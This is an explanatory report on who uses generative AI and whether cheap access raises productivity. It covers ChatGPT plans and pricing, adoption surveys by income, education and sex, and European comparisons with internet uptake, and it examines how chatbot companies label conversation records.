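# Who gains from cheap access to AI, and does it raise productivity?

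## What the question asks and how it can be tested

Generative artificial intelligence (AI) is software that produces text, computer code or images in response to a request in ordinary language. It became a mass product after the American company OpenAI launched its chatbot, ChatGPT, in November 2022. Economists have since studied how much it raises productivity, which is what people and firms produce for the time and money they put in, and who benefits. By late 2026, price is mostly no longer the obstacle, because anyone with a phone, an internet connection and an account in a country where ChatGPT operates can use a capable model for free. The open question is how people use it and with what results.

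### What cheap access means in late 2026

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in all in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (29 September 2026). It had 900 million in late February, according to CTV News. Google's rival chatbot, Gemini, passed one billion monthly users in October after adding 350 million in a year, according to Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026). Many people also use AI without opening a chatbot. Google's AI Mode, which answers search queries with generated text, had over a billion monthly users by July, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Gemini Reaches 950 Million Monthly Active Users*.

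These totals overlap because many people use more than one product. Monthly and weekly counts also can't be compared directly, since a monthly count includes someone who opened the app once in four weeks and a weekly count may not. In either count, a teenager who asked for one recipe counts as much as a programmer who used the tool all day.

Users of ChatGPT's free plan can send unlimited everyday text messages, barring abuse, and can have the chatbot search the web. File uploads, data analysis and image creation have separate limits, and users in some countries see advertisements, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ*. Unlimited messaging began in August 2026, when OpenAI announced it in *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026).

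Paid ChatGPT plans have higher usage limits and, from the $20 plan upwards, a stronger model. The US prices below come from OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Go* and *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*. The models listed for each plan come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, as that page stood in early December.

| Plan | Price per month | Strongest model in ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | GPT-5.6 Luna |
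| Go | $8 at launch | GPT-5.6 Luna, with higher limits on files, images and data analysis |
| Plus | $20 | GPT-6 Sol, or GPT-6.2 where it has arrived |
| Pro | $100, $200 or $500 | GPT-6 Pro, which runs on GPT-6 Astra |

The August change gave free users more chats but a weaker model than paying customers get (The Decoder, *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*). That model is Luna, the fastest and cheapest in the GPT-5.6 family. It is less certain which version of Luna free users have. OpenAI promised them GPT-6 Luna in the 7 October entry of its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), but its help pages still listed the older version two months later.

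Most ChatGPT users are on the free plan. Earlier in 2026 OpenAI had more than 900 million weekly users and a little over 50 million subscribers, or roughly one in eighteen. The more expensive plans are unaffordable in much of the world. *Who Uses AI (and How)?*, Imas's running review of research on AI adoption, cites a calculation that a ChatGPT Pro subscription would cost 38.6 months of income in low-income countries. That figure is consistent with a year on the $200-a-month plan for someone earning about $62 a month.

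### The chain from access to output

*Access* means being able to use an AI tool at little or no cost, whether or not one does. Access alone is far from enough to make an economy richer. Suppose an insurance clerk who settles customers' claims can open ChatGPT at work. Several things still have to go right, one after another, before anyone's output or pay changes.

The clerk first has to use it. *Adoption* means using the tool at all within a stated period. The period matters because the share of people who used AI in the past year is always at least as large as the share who used it yesterday. Even programmers can be very slow to adopt tools they have access to. Fiona Chen and James Stratton, in a 2026 study that Imas summarises, examined the work records of 100,000 software engineers at 500 firms. Eighteen months after their employers bought licences for AI coding tools, only about half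 had begun to use them.

*Depth of use* is the share of suitable work that a user does with the tool. Suitable work is work that a given model could help with, and its share of the tasks in a job or an economy is called *exposure*. If a model could help with half of the clerk's tasks and the clerk uses it for a fifth of those, the clerk uses it for a tenth of the job's tasks. Depth can fall after an early rise. When Microsoft introduced its Copilot assistant in one of its own divisions, use spiked and then crashed because employees had no protected time to learn and experiment, and managers had to change their approach to restore it.

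The clerk also needs *skill in using AI*, which is the ability to choose suitable tasks, instruct the model, and check and improve what it returns. *Prompting*, the wording of the request, is only one part of this skill. A clerk who writes excellent prompts can still send out a letter quoting the wrong policy if they don't check the output.

If all that goes well, the clerk writes the letter in ten minutes instead of fifteen, or writes a clearer one in the same fifteen, though checking the draft can use up the time saved. *Pass-through* is the share of time saved with AI that becomes extra output, pay or profit. The clerk may use the five minutes to settle more claims, or may have an easier afternoon, in which case pass-through is zero even though the tool worked.

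With AI tools, the engineers Chen and Stratton studied increased their coding activity by 8.5 per cent and finished tasks 8.7 per cent faster, with no measurable loss of quality. Yet output across the sample did not grow, although it rose at companies whose main product is software. It did not rise at companies that use software internally, such as a retailer maintaining a website.

Economists measure productivity in two main ways. *Labour productivity* is output per hour worked. *Total factor productivity* is output relative to all inputs, both labour and capital, so it excludes gains that come only from buying more equipment. An insurer that spends heavily on AI servers may raise its labour productivity a lot but its total factor productivity hardly at all.

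A gain can vanish at any link, and the losses compound because each link passes on only a fraction of what reaches it. Imas calls everything between access and realised value the "adoption margin", and argues that controlled experiments leave most of it out by giving people a tool, a well-defined task and usually some training.

### Two answers

Wide access to AI may benefit most people and, through them, the economy. In this scenario, which Imas calls "catch-up", prices fall, tools improve, employers train their staff, and less experienced workers, who tend to gain most in experiments, start using AI as often and as well as everyone else. In the alternative, "lock-in", access mainly benefits people who were already skilled and motivated. They adopt AI early, learn quickly and tend to work for organisations that support them, so their advantage grows. Imas does not forecast either outcome,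 but judges that without training and encouragement from employers, adoption has so far been higher among people who already had an advantage.

*Skill compression* means that AI helps weaker performers most, so the gap between them and stronger performers shrinks. *Skill amplification* means that AI helps stronger performers most, so the gap grows. An example is two clerks who settle 10 and 20 claims a day, with invented figures for how AI affects each.

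| Case | Weaker clerk | Stronger clerk | Stronger clerk's output as a multiple of weaker clerk's | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10 | 20 | 2.0 | 30 |
| Compression (gains of 40% and 10%) | 14 | 22 | 1.6 | 36 |
| Amplification (gains of 10% and 40%) | 11 | 28 | 2.5 | 39 |
| Compressing tool, but only the stronger clerk uses it | 10 | 22 | 2.2 | 32 |

Total output rises most under amplification here, so greater inequality need not mean lower productivity. In the last row, the tool would narrow the gap if both clerks used it, but the gap widens because only one does. This is close to the pattern in the research, where experiments that assign the tool tend to find that it narrows gaps, while voluntary use tends to widen them.

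Whether AI appears to narrow the gap between workers can also depend on the measure. If AI raised the weaker clerk from 10 claims to 13 and the stronger from 20 to 24, the weaker clerk would have gained 30 per cent and the stronger 20 per cent, which looks like compression. But the gap would have grown from 10 claims to 11, and if a manager paid a bonus for each claim, the difference between their bonuses would have grown too.

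### Today's models and the models in the studies

Since 2022, access to AI has widened and the models have improved. To separate the two effects, economists can consider a *fixed-capability model*, whose abilities stay constant while more people gain access to it and learn to use it. "Current-level AI" is a model fixed at today's abilities. If no company released a better model after December 2026, for example, firms and households would keep learning what the existing ones are good for, and any growth that followed would come from wider adoption, deeper use, more skill and better pass-through.

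AI models change quickly, while a field trial takes months to run and longer to write up. Almost every study therefore tests one particular model, which is usually out of date by the time the results appear. The 2023 trial by Otis and colleagues with small-business owners in Kenya, for instance, used an adviser built on GPT-4. OpenAI says that between 22 September and 26 October 2026 it added GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra to Work and Codex, its tools for office tasks and programming. By early December customers could choose GPT-6.2.

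The gap between versions can be large. OpenAI found that, on a set of financial, medical and legal questions, GPT-5.6 Luna gave answers with at least one factual error about 62 per cent less often than GPT-5.5 Instant, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so 68 per cent less often. Free users received Luna as their default within days of that announcement, without having to pay, learn anything or notice the change.

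It is hard to know how well results from older models apply to newer ones. An estimate of the average gain from an older model is probably too low for tasks at which that model often failed. It is harder to guess who would gain most from a better model. It might write a clerk's whole letter, so that the clerk's own skill matters less, which would narrow the gap between stronger and weaker workers. It might equally bring the largest gains to the few people who can give it a week's work and judge the result. Each result should therefore be reported with the model's name and date, but reviews often omit them. Imas, for example, names the model in the Kenyan trial but not in most of the others.

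Model changes also make it harder to interpret studies that follow one workforce for a long time. If the clerks are faster in September than in March, they may have learned to use the tool, or the supplier may have replaced the model.

### What each kind of study can establish

In a *randomised experiment*, researchers decide by lot who gets the tool. This makes the two groups alike on average, including in talent and motivation, so any later difference larger than chance would produce comes from the tool. This is the cleanest way to establish cause, but it measures only the effect of whatever the researchers assigned. If they told people to write a particular letter with ChatGPT, the result shows what happens once people use the tool, not whether they would adopt it. If they only offered access and half the group took it up, a 10 per cent gain among users appears as a 5 per cent gain for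 the group. The 5 per cent figure is the relevant one for an employer deciding whether to offer the tool, while the 10 per cent figure is relevant to a clerk deciding whether to use it, provided the clerk resembles the people who took it up.

Experiments also tend to be short and small relative to the market. A trial with a few hundred insurance clerks cannot show what happens to pay once clerks at every insurer work faster.

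A *comparison over time* follows people or firms before and after AI arrives. A before-and-after figure mixes the effect of AI with everything else that changed in those months, so researchers usually subtract the change in a comparison group, a method called difference-in-differences. If an insurer with AI licences settles 12 per cent more claims than a year earlier, and a similar insurer without them settles 7 per cent more, the estimated effect is 5 percentage points. Chen and Stratton used this method on firms that bought licences at different dates. The estimate holds only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without AI, and a firm that buys AI may already have been expanding. However, the method can cover real workplaces for years and can detect changes in employment and pay that short experiments miss.

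A *survey* is the best way to learn how many people use AI, how often and for what, provided the sample represents the population. It is much weaker as evidence of AI's effects. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked data on 18,000 Danish workers to tax records and found that those who took up ChatGPT were already earning more before it existed, as Imas reports. Comparing the pay of users and non-users today would therefore mistake that earlier gap for an effect of ChatGPT. Surveys that ask about time saved have a further weakness, because respondents have to guess how long the work would have taken without AI.

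Researchers measure outcomes in different units, such as minutes, exam marks and graders' ratings. To compare effects on a common scale, they convert them to *standard deviations* (SDs), a measure of how spread out a set of scores is. If clerks' letters average 70 marks out of 100 with an SD of 10, and the marks follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of the letters score between 60 and 80. A tool that raises the average to 74 has an effect of 0.4 SD, enough to move an average clerk ahead of about 66 in every 100 colleagues who work without it. Among hand-picked clerks whose letters have an SD of only 5, the same four marks would count as 0.8 SD, so one study may show a larger effect than another only because its participants were more alike.

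## Surveys of who uses AI and how often

In the Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked 5,119 American adults in February whether they "ever use" a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot. Forty-nine per cent said yes, and 24 per cent used one at least once a day.

The share of workers that surveys find using AI depends heavily on the question. Thirty-eight per cent of Pew's employed respondents used chatbots for tasks at work. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports that in March 2026, 55 per cent of workers had used AI on the job for at least one of 11 tasks, such as writing instructions or searching for technical help. The bureau's examples of AI included voice recognition and virtual agents, and a list of tasks helps people remember their use, so a higher figure than Pew's is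 unsurprising. The polling company Gallup found 52 per cent in the second quarter, according to Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026). The British pollster Focaldata (2026) found that 65 per cent of British and American workers had used AI at least once in their job, which includes people who tried it once and gave up.

| Survey | People asked | What counted as use | Any use | Daily use |
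|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues, February 2026 | US adults | Ever uses a chatbot, for any purpose | 49% | 24% |
| U.S. Census Bureau, March 2026 | US workers | AI at work for any of 11 tasks | 55% | 13% |
| Gallup, second quarter of 2026 | US workers | AI in their job | 52% | 15% |
| Focaldata, February–March 2026 | UK and US workers | Ever used AI in their job | 65% | Under 20% |

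The Census figure for daily use works out at about 13 per cent, because 24 per cent of the 55 per cent had used AI every day in the previous week. The three workplace surveys agree much more closely on daily use, at roughly one American worker in seven, than on whether workers use AI at all.

### Income and education

The most widely quoted figures on income come from an earlier Census survey of about 30,000 households, carried out in June 2025 and published in April 2026 (U.S. Census Bureau, 2026). Among adults in households with incomes of $150,000 or more, 76.7 per cent reported using AI in the previous two months, compared with 40.2 per cent in households below $25,000, according to USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI*. Use varied about as much by education, from 74.9 per cent of people with a bachelor's degree to 46.1 per cent of those with only a high-school diploma and 29.6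 per cent of those who did not finish high school. *Who Benefits From AI* (Bailey, 2026) uses the same data but gives slightly higher figures of 42 per cent for the poorest households and 33 per cent for people who did not finish high school, probably because it treats incomplete answers differently.

The bureau asked whether *anyone in the household* had used AI, although these percentages are often repeated as the share of people who use it. A couple with two teenagers is more likely to say yes than a person living alone, even if each person is equally likely to use AI. Richer households tend to have more members, so part of the income gap may come from household size. Household size may also help explain why adults between 40 and 54, many of whom have children at school, reported more household use than those between 25 and 39. In Pew's survey, which asked people about themselves, use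 falls with age, from 66 per cent of adults under 30 to 23 per cent of those aged 65 and over.

The income gap in Pew's survey is narrower too. Forty-one per cent of lower-income adults use a chatbot, compared with 49 per cent of middle-income adults and 66 per cent of upper-income adults. But Pew's lower tier extends to about $51,900 for a family of three, so it includes many people who are better off than the Census Bureau's poorest group. Use rises with income in both surveys, though neither is enough to establish the exact size of the gap between individuals.

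*Who Uses Artificial Intelligence and Who Resists* (Ford and Ford, 2026), a bulletin from the Phoenix Center, a policy institute in Washington, tries to separate income from related factors. It uses the June 2025 responses of 7,209 adults and compares people of the same age, education, sex, race, location and telework status. The gap in AI use between the richest and poorest households was 37 percentage points before these adjustments and 21 points after them. People with a graduate degree were 26 points more likely to use AI than those with no college education, other things equal. People aged 70 or older were 33 points less likely to use it than those under 30.

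Ford and Ford conclude that the divide is a problem of skills and education, not access. Their best evidence is that households with incomes of $25,000 to $50,000 were no more likely to use AI than those below $25,000, after adjusting for other differences. If the price of a device or a connection were the main barrier, use should rise across that range. But the 21-point gap at the top of the income scale still needs an explanation, and the comparison did not adjust for household size.

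### Daily use and depth

The gap between high and low earners is far wider in daily use of AI at work than in adoption. The Financial Times and Focaldata polled 2,365 people in Britain and 1,754 in the United States between 26 February and 9 March 2026. The Financial Times' *High earners race ahead on AI as workplace divide widens* reports that more than 60 per cent of the best-paid workers used AI every day, against 16 per cent of lower earners.

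The best-paid group in the headline must be much smaller than the lower-paid one, however. Fewer than one in five of all workers used AI daily. If 16 per cent of lower earners and at least that share of middle earners did so, the best-paid group, with a rate of 60 per cent, can make up at most about 9 per cent of the workforce.

The main differences in AI use are also between occupations. Lawyers, accountants and software developers use AI at similar rates whether they are junior or senior, and much more than people in lower-paid occupations in the same industries. Depth of use is the share of a person's suitable tasks that they do with AI. A lawyer who reads and drafts all day has far more suitable tasks than a warehouse packer, so a packer who never uses a chatbot may be missing few chances to use AI. The gap in daily use therefore exaggerates the gap in depth, and none of these pollsters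 measured depth.

Most of the education gap in AI use at work arises because less-educated workers are less likely to start using it. In the March 2026 Census survey, 46 per cent of workers with a bachelor's degree had used AI at work to interpret, translate or summarise information, against 16 per cent of those with a high-school diploma or less. Among workers who had adopted AI, 75 per cent of graduates and 59 per cent of the less-educated group had used it in the previous week.

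Ford and Ford counted how many of seven purposes, such as schoolwork or brainstorming, each household that had adopted AI reported. The average was 2.4. Income made little difference to the count except at the very top, while age and education mattered at every level. They report that users over 60 had about 54 per cent fewer purposes than those under 30, but this treats a coefficient on a logarithmic scale as a plain percentage. The correct conversion gives roughly 42 per cent. The count is also only a rough guide to how heavily people use AI, because someone who drafts contracts with it for eight hours a day reports just one purpose.

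Pew has tracked chatbot use by age and gender since 2024, and some gaps have closed. Gottfried and colleagues found that use rose steeply among people in their 30s and 40s, who are now roughly level with adults under 30, while those aged 50 and over remain well behind. Women have almost caught up with men. In 2024, 39 per cent of American men and 28 per cent of women had used a chatbot. By February 2026 the figures were 50 and 47 per cent, according to Pew's *The gender gap in AI* (2026). But 27 per cent of men used one daily, compared with 20 per cent of women. The gap in daily use is larger at work. Among workers who had adopted AI, 30 per cent of men and 17 per cent of women told the Census Bureau that they had used it every day in the previous week.

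NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) shows the gap between men and women narrowing more slowly, over a shorter period. Between April and November 2025, the gap in personal use shrank from 12 points to 9 and the gap in work use from 14 to 12. NORC interviewed only about 1,100 to 1,250 adults each time, so changes of two or three points could easily be chance. Pew's larger survey is better evidence that women have caught up in adoption. It is unknown whether they are also catching up in daily use, because Pew has no comparable earlier figures by sex.

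### Who pays for the tools

Many people who use AI for work don't get it through their employer. In early April 2026, the research group Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos surveyed US adults, including 373 employed people who had used AI for work in the past week. Of these, half had used their own subscription or no subscription, a third had used a service their employer paid for or provided, and 11 per cent had used both kinds (Ipsos, 2026). A firm that counts only its own licences would miss much of its staff's AI use.

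People with paid access use AI more for work. Epoch AI's *Half of employed AI users now use it for work* reports that 38 per cent of employed AI users on free plans used AI at least as much for work as for personal tasks, compared with 58 per cent of those who paid for their own subscription and 76 per cent of those whose employer provided one. Epoch AI notes that a licence may prompt people to use AI, or employers may buy licences for staff whose work already suits it. Workers who pay $20 a month themselves have presumably already found a use for the tool.

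Employers have been adopting AI quickly, though from a low base. In Gallup's second-quarter survey, 47 per cent of employees said their organisation had adopted AI tools, up from 41 per cent the previous quarter. Fewer get practical support. In an Ipsos poll for Google, 27 per cent of workers said their organisation provided AI tools and 14 per cent said it had offered AI training in the past year, although 65 per cent had some interest in training. The Financial Times and Focaldata found that company training was the factor most strongly correlated with AI use at work, but only experiments can confirm that training causes greater use.

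### The Danish study of 18,000 workers

Differences between occupations make it hard to tell whether low use reflects a worker's choices or the job. Humlum and Vestergaard's *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers* (2024) avoids much of this problem by surveying 18,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations where ChatGPT could plausibly help. The survey responses were linked to official registers, so the data on past earnings did not depend on respondents' memory.

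ChatGPT had already spread widely among these workers, particularly the younger and less experienced, which is encouraging for skill compression. But women were 16 percentage points less likely than men to have used it for work. Users had also earned slightly more than non-users before ChatGPT existed, even though they had spent less time in their jobs, which normally goes with lower pay. The earnings difference was small, so it is weak evidence of a lasting divide.

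The workers saw a lot of potential in ChatGPT, but many said they held back because their employers restricted its use and they felt they needed training first.

Humlum and Vestergaard also ran an experiment to find out whether some workers weren't using AI because they didn't know what it could do. They told workers how AI could help in their line of work. According to Ford and Ford, this changed what the workers believed about the tool but had little effect on whether they adopted it. Ford and Ford take this as a sign that some non-users have made a deliberate choice. The barriers the workers named suggest another possible explanation, because learning about time savings does not lift an employer's ban on ChatGPT or provide the training a worker wants. Both explanations imply that publicity about what AI can do will not close the gap, but only the second implies that employers could close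 it by changing their rules and training their staff.

The study also dates from December 2024, long before free users could send unlimited messages to a current model. American women have since caught up with men in adoption, and Danish women may have too.

### Why people do not use AI

Most people in the United States who do not use AI say they do not want it. Pew asked 2,502 non-users to rate five possible reasons for not using AI, and each person could rate several as major.

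| Reason for not using chatbots | Major reason | Minor reason |
|---|---|---|
| Not interested | 60% | 23% |
| Concern about how personal information will be used | 54% | 24% |
| Do not trust the information to be accurate | 45% | 30% |
| Do not know how to use them | 29% | 26% |
| Others will judge them | 3% | 11% |

Two-thirds of the non-users thought they were unlikely to use a chatbot in the next 12 months, and 40 per cent said "not at all likely". If they are right, adoption among American adults will soon grow much more slowly than it has since 2024.

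Lack of interest may partly reflect lack of knowledge. Someone who has never seen a chatbot rewrite a difficult letter to a landlord has little reason to be interested in one, and would probably report a lack of interest before admitting to not knowing how to use it. Pew also did not offer cost, employer rules or lack of suitable work as reasons, so the survey cannot show whether these matter, and price may still be an obstacle.

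In the June 2025 Census data, 32 per cent of non-users who gave a definite answer had actively opted out of AI, according to Ford and Ford. The other two-thirds had simply not used it, and they are the more promising audience for training, since nothing suggests that they object to AI. Other things equal, women were 7.5 percentage points more likely than men to have opted out, while income and education made almost no difference.

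Many workers in other countries are just as detached from AI. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, surveyed about 80,000 workers in eight countries in 2025. Depending on the country, between 16 and 40 per cent neither used AI nor felt they needed training in it. These workers were more often older and in manual jobs. Some of them may be right about their own work. A roofer may not need a chatbot while repairing a roof, but he might find one useful for quotes and invoices.

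### Europe and the comparison with the internet

Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, allows better comparisons between countries because it asks the same question everywhere. In 2025, 32.7 per cent of people aged 16 to 74 in the EU had used a generative AI tool in the previous three months, as had 63.8 per cent of those aged 16 to 24. The share was 49.0 per cent among people with a high level of education, 25.7 per cent among those with a middle level and 22.3 per cent among those with no more than lower secondary schooling. Watanabe (October 2026) reports these figures in *Is the education gap in generative AI use smaller than the internet's* and considers what they mean for catching up.

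New technologies usually reach educated people first, so an education gap in AI use three years after launch is normal. The gap is more usefully judged against those of other technologies at the same stage. For each country, Watanabe took the overall rate of generative AI use in 2025 and found the year when internet use was closest to that rate, within five percentage points. Watanabe then measured the gap between people with high and low education in both years.

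In Spain, 37.9 per cent of people used generative AI in 2025, similar to the 36.6 per cent who used the internet in 2003. Generative AI use varied less by education, at 50.6 per cent among the highly educated and 20.2 per cent among the least educated, a gap of about 30 points. The corresponding rates for the internet in 2003 were 71.2 and 14.9 per cent, a gap of 56 points.

Watanabe could compare the education gap in generative AI use with the earlier gap in internet use for 16 of 35 countries, using internet data from 2003 to 2010. The median gap was 28.6 points for generative AI, about half the 56.4 points for the internet. The gap was smaller for generative AI in 15 of the 16 countries.

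The true difference is probably smaller than that, because Europeans are better educated than they were twenty years ago. With more people in the group that uses a technology most, overall use can reach 38 per cent while the rate within each group is still modest, which limits how wide the gap between groups can be. Watanabe ran two checks that allow for this. One compared years in which people with medium education had the same use rate, and the other recalculated past internet use with today's mix of education levels. Generative AI's gap was still smaller, but by only about 10 to 11 points instead of 28. Each check covered just seven or eight countries, and not the same ones, so the drop also reflects the change of countries.

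Pupils also complicate the comparison, because a 17-year-old still at school counts as having low education, and young people use AI a lot. In Czechia, 47.2 per cent of the low-education group used generative AI, compared with 35.4 per cent of the whole population. This can narrow the gap between education groups even if older, less-educated workers haven't caught up. Watanabe therefore repeated the comparison for people aged 25 to 54 only, and the generative AI gap was smaller than the internet gap in all 12 countries with data, by a median of about 22 points.

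The evidence from the ratio between the groups is less secure. Highly educated people were about 2.8 times as likely as the least educated to use generative AI, compared with 3.9 times for the internet at the matched date. But the difference between these ratios stopped being statistically reliable when Watanabe left out the five countries whose matched year was also the first year of their internet data. Watanabe also used online banking to test whether later technologies always have smaller gaps, and found no sign that they do. The ratio for banking was larger than the ratio for the internet in 12 of 15 countries.

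Most of the unmatched countries, including Germany, France, the Netherlands, Denmark and Sweden, adopted the internet early, and their internet use was already above the 2025 level of generative AI use when the data begin. The result therefore applies mainly to southern and eastern Europe, where generative AI probably began with an education gap about 10 to 28 points narrower than the internet's. Cheap access may be part of the reason. Going online in 2003 meant buying a computer and paying for a connection, while most people who tried a chatbot in 2025 already had a phone they could use.

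A narrower gap at the start makes catch-up in *adoption* more likely, but Eurostat has only one year of generative AI data, so it is too early to tell whether the gap is closing. However, Bick, Blandin and Deming, whose work Watanabe cites, compared technologies by years since launch and found that generative AI spread across education groups in the United States much as the personal computer had. Carl Benedikt Frey, an economic historian at Oxford, told the Financial Times that the computer gap evened out as use became widespread, but that a gap lasting a decade or two would be more worrying.

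Depth of use may follow a different course from adoption. Writing about the internet in 2003, Van Dijk and Hacker argued that gaps in physical access could close as the technology spread to everyone, while gaps in skill and use were likely to grow. The American figures for men and women partly fit that prediction, with near-equal adoption but unequal daily use.

Rates vary widely between countries even within Watanabe's sample, from 17 per cent in Turkey to 47 per cent in Estonia. Poorer parts of the world are much harder to survey. Ford and Ford describe a study by Liu and Wang in which web-traffic data up to early 2024 suggested that low-income countries accounted for less than 1 per cent of ChatGPT traffic. That figure predates most of the growth in free use, so it is a poor guide to their share today.

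### What the surveys miss

Pollsters keep changing their questions, which makes trends less certain than they look. In 2024 Pew asked only people who had heard of chatbots whether they "have ever used" one. In 2026 it asked everyone whether they "ever use" one. A person who tried ChatGPT once and abandoned it would have said yes to the old question but might say no to the new one, so the rise from 33 to 49 per cent, if anything, understates the growth in use. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) explains that the company changed its wording between its July and October polls and replaced its questions about who paid for each service with one overall question. Its October results on payment are therefore not strictly comparable with those from April.

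People are also poor judges of how much time AI saves them. The Census Bureau asked workers who had used AI in the previous week how many more hours they would have needed without it. Sixty-one per cent said one hour or more, 10 per cent said it had saved no time and 3 per cent said it had slowed them down. In Indeed's survey, over 80 per cent of AI users said they saved at least an hour *a day*. The samples and countries differ, but a gap this large suggests that many respondents were guessing.

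Surveys also miss some AI use because people do not think of it as using AI. Sixty per cent of American adults told Pew that they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, while 49 per cent said they used a chatbot. So at least 11 per cent of adults read AI-written answers but do not report using a chatbot. A further 10 per cent were not sure whether they read the summaries. Many people also use AI inside office software. Ipsos found that 61 per cent of Microsoft Copilot users reached it through products such as Word, Excel or Teams. Browsing records can capture some of the use that questionnaires miss.

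Surveys depend on who agrees to answer. Only about 3 per cent of the people Pew originally approached for its panel took part in the February survey, after refusals at every stage. Pew weights the answers to match the population by age, education, race and frequency of internet use, which removes much of the distortion but can't remove all of it. People who enjoy answering online surveys may well also be more willing to use a chatbot.

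Self-selection is a far more serious problem in a survey that the AI company Anthropic ran among 81,000 users of its chatbot, Claude. Bailey reports that the largest self-reported productivity gains came at both ends of the pay scale. High earners were the most enthusiastic, while low-wage workers often gained because AI let them take on tasks they couldn't do before. But all the respondents had chosen to use Claude, which only 6 per cent of American adults do according to Pew, and then chose to answer. Low-paid workers who found Claude useless had probably stopped using it before the survey, and a large sample doesn't correct for their absence.

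The Census survey of June 2025, which started from a random sample, found instead that the share of people reporting productivity gains rose steadily with income. Among adults in households that had used AI, 53 per cent of those with incomes above $150,000 said it made them more productive, against 30 per cent of those below $25,000. The two results are compatible if a minority of low-paid workers gain a great deal from AI and most of the rest have found little use for it.

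## Records of what people do with AI

Chatbot companies store the messages people send, so their records show what users did rather than what they remember doing. One sample can hold a million conversations, too many for people to read, and users would object to people reading them. The companies therefore use AI models to label the conversations, and they publish only the totals.

### How software labels conversations

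OpenAI samples 100,000 messages a month from ChatGPT's personal plans. Software removes names and other identifying details, and a language model then answers set questions about each message, such as whether it looks like part of someone's job. The model also receives some of the earlier conversation. OpenAI's published instructions to the model give "rewrite this HR complaint" as an example of work and "does ice reduce pimples?" as an example of non-work. OpenAI adds small random amounts to the totals so that nobody can trace them back to a single message. Anthropic's system, Clio, labels whole conversations and then groups similar ones into clusters.

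The purpose of a message is often unclear from its words. A question about how kidneys filter blood could come from a nurse, a student or a worried patient. In *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, Daepp and Slaughter (2026) had two people and an AI model sort conversations with Microsoft's free Bing Copilot chatbot into categories such as schooling, paid work and leisure. The two people agreed with each other 69.8 per cent of the time, and the model agreed with one of them 73.8 per cent of the time, so the model matched a person's choice about as often as a second person did.

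Other checks are much weaker. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used an AI to label 17 features of conversations, such as how much was at stake. For each feature, they labelled ten conversations by hand and compared their labels with the AI's. Only 56 per cent matched at first, so they rewrote the AI's instructions until all of them did. A model that is right three-quarters of the time would still get ten out of ten about once in 18 tries. The same ten conversations had also guided the rewriting, so the perfect score is weak evidence of accuracy on new ones.

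Labelling errors usually make groups look more alike than they are. Suppose 40 per cent of one group's messages and 20 per cent of another's are about work, and the model mislabels one in ten messages of each kind. The measured shares would be 42 and 26 per cent, so a gap of 20 points would shrink to 16. Errors are a bigger problem when the model mislabels one group's messages more often than the other's, because they can create a gap that does not exist.

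### Work and personal use of ChatGPT

Work's share of messages on ChatGPT's personal plans fell from 47 per cent in June 2024 to 27 per cent a year later, according to *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025). Work messages still more than tripled, from 213 million to 716 million a day, but other messages grew eightfold. Most of the shift came from existing users changing how they used ChatGPT, not from new users who were less interested in work.

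The share of ChatGPT use that was for work kept falling until at least December 2025, according to Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026). OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* reports that the balance between work and other uses followed past trends in the first quarter of 2026.

A fall in the work share of ChatGPT use on personal plans does not mean that people are giving up AI at work, because OpenAI's figures leave out accounts that employers buy, as well as Codex, its programming tool. If an insurer buys licences and its clerks move their work to the new accounts, that share falls even if they use ChatGPT more than before.

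In July 2025, 700 million ChatGPT users sent 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 each. If 27 per cent of those messages concerned work, the average user sent about one work message a day. Many users have no job, so the average worker who uses ChatGPT for work must have sent more than that, but the figures still suggest that most people used it lightly.

People at work mostly want ChatGPT to produce something. Chatterji and colleagues divided messages into "asking" for information or advice, "doing" a task, and "expressing" a feeling or view. About 56 per cent of work messages were "doing", and nearly three-quarters of those involved writing. About two-thirds of all writing messages asked ChatGPT to edit, translate or otherwise change text that the user supplied. By August 2026, "doing" was more than twice as common at work as elsewhere, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026).

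Educated users and those in well-paid professions were much more likely to use ChatGPT for work, and when they did, they asked for information and advice relatively more often. Chatterji and colleagues argue that ChatGPT therefore creates economic value mainly by helping people make better decisions, especially in jobs that depend on knowledge. That is plausible, but they measured what people asked for, not whether their decisions improved.

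People also use ChatGPT for tasks outside their own occupation. Chin and Richmond (2026), in *Work at the Frontier*, found that 16.8 per cent of work messages concerned tasks that traditionally belong to another occupation. Among messages about tasks specific to some occupation, the share was 43.5 per cent. For example, a shop owner might write her own advertisement instead of hiring a copywriter. This could help people who lack specialist skills or the money to hire specialists, which would favour skill compression. But a request for an advertisement does not show whether the result was any good.

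### Heavy and typical users

OpenAI uses the term "capability overhang" for the gap between what its models can do and what most people get from them. *Ending the Capability Overhang* reports that the typical "power user" uses seven times as many "thinking capabilities" as the typical user. This is measured in reasoning tokens, the pieces of text a model generates while working out an answer. According to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, power users are those above the 95th percentile of use, and the typical user is the median *paying* user. Most people are on the free plan, so the gap between power users and everyone else is probably wider.

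AI use also varies widely among people with the same employer. At OpenAI's business customers, workers at the 95th percentile sent six times as many messages as the median employee, and 17 times as many about coding, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI report reveals a 6x productivity gap*. Despite the headline, these figures measure messages sent, not productivity. Part of the gap probably reflects how much of each person's work suits AI.

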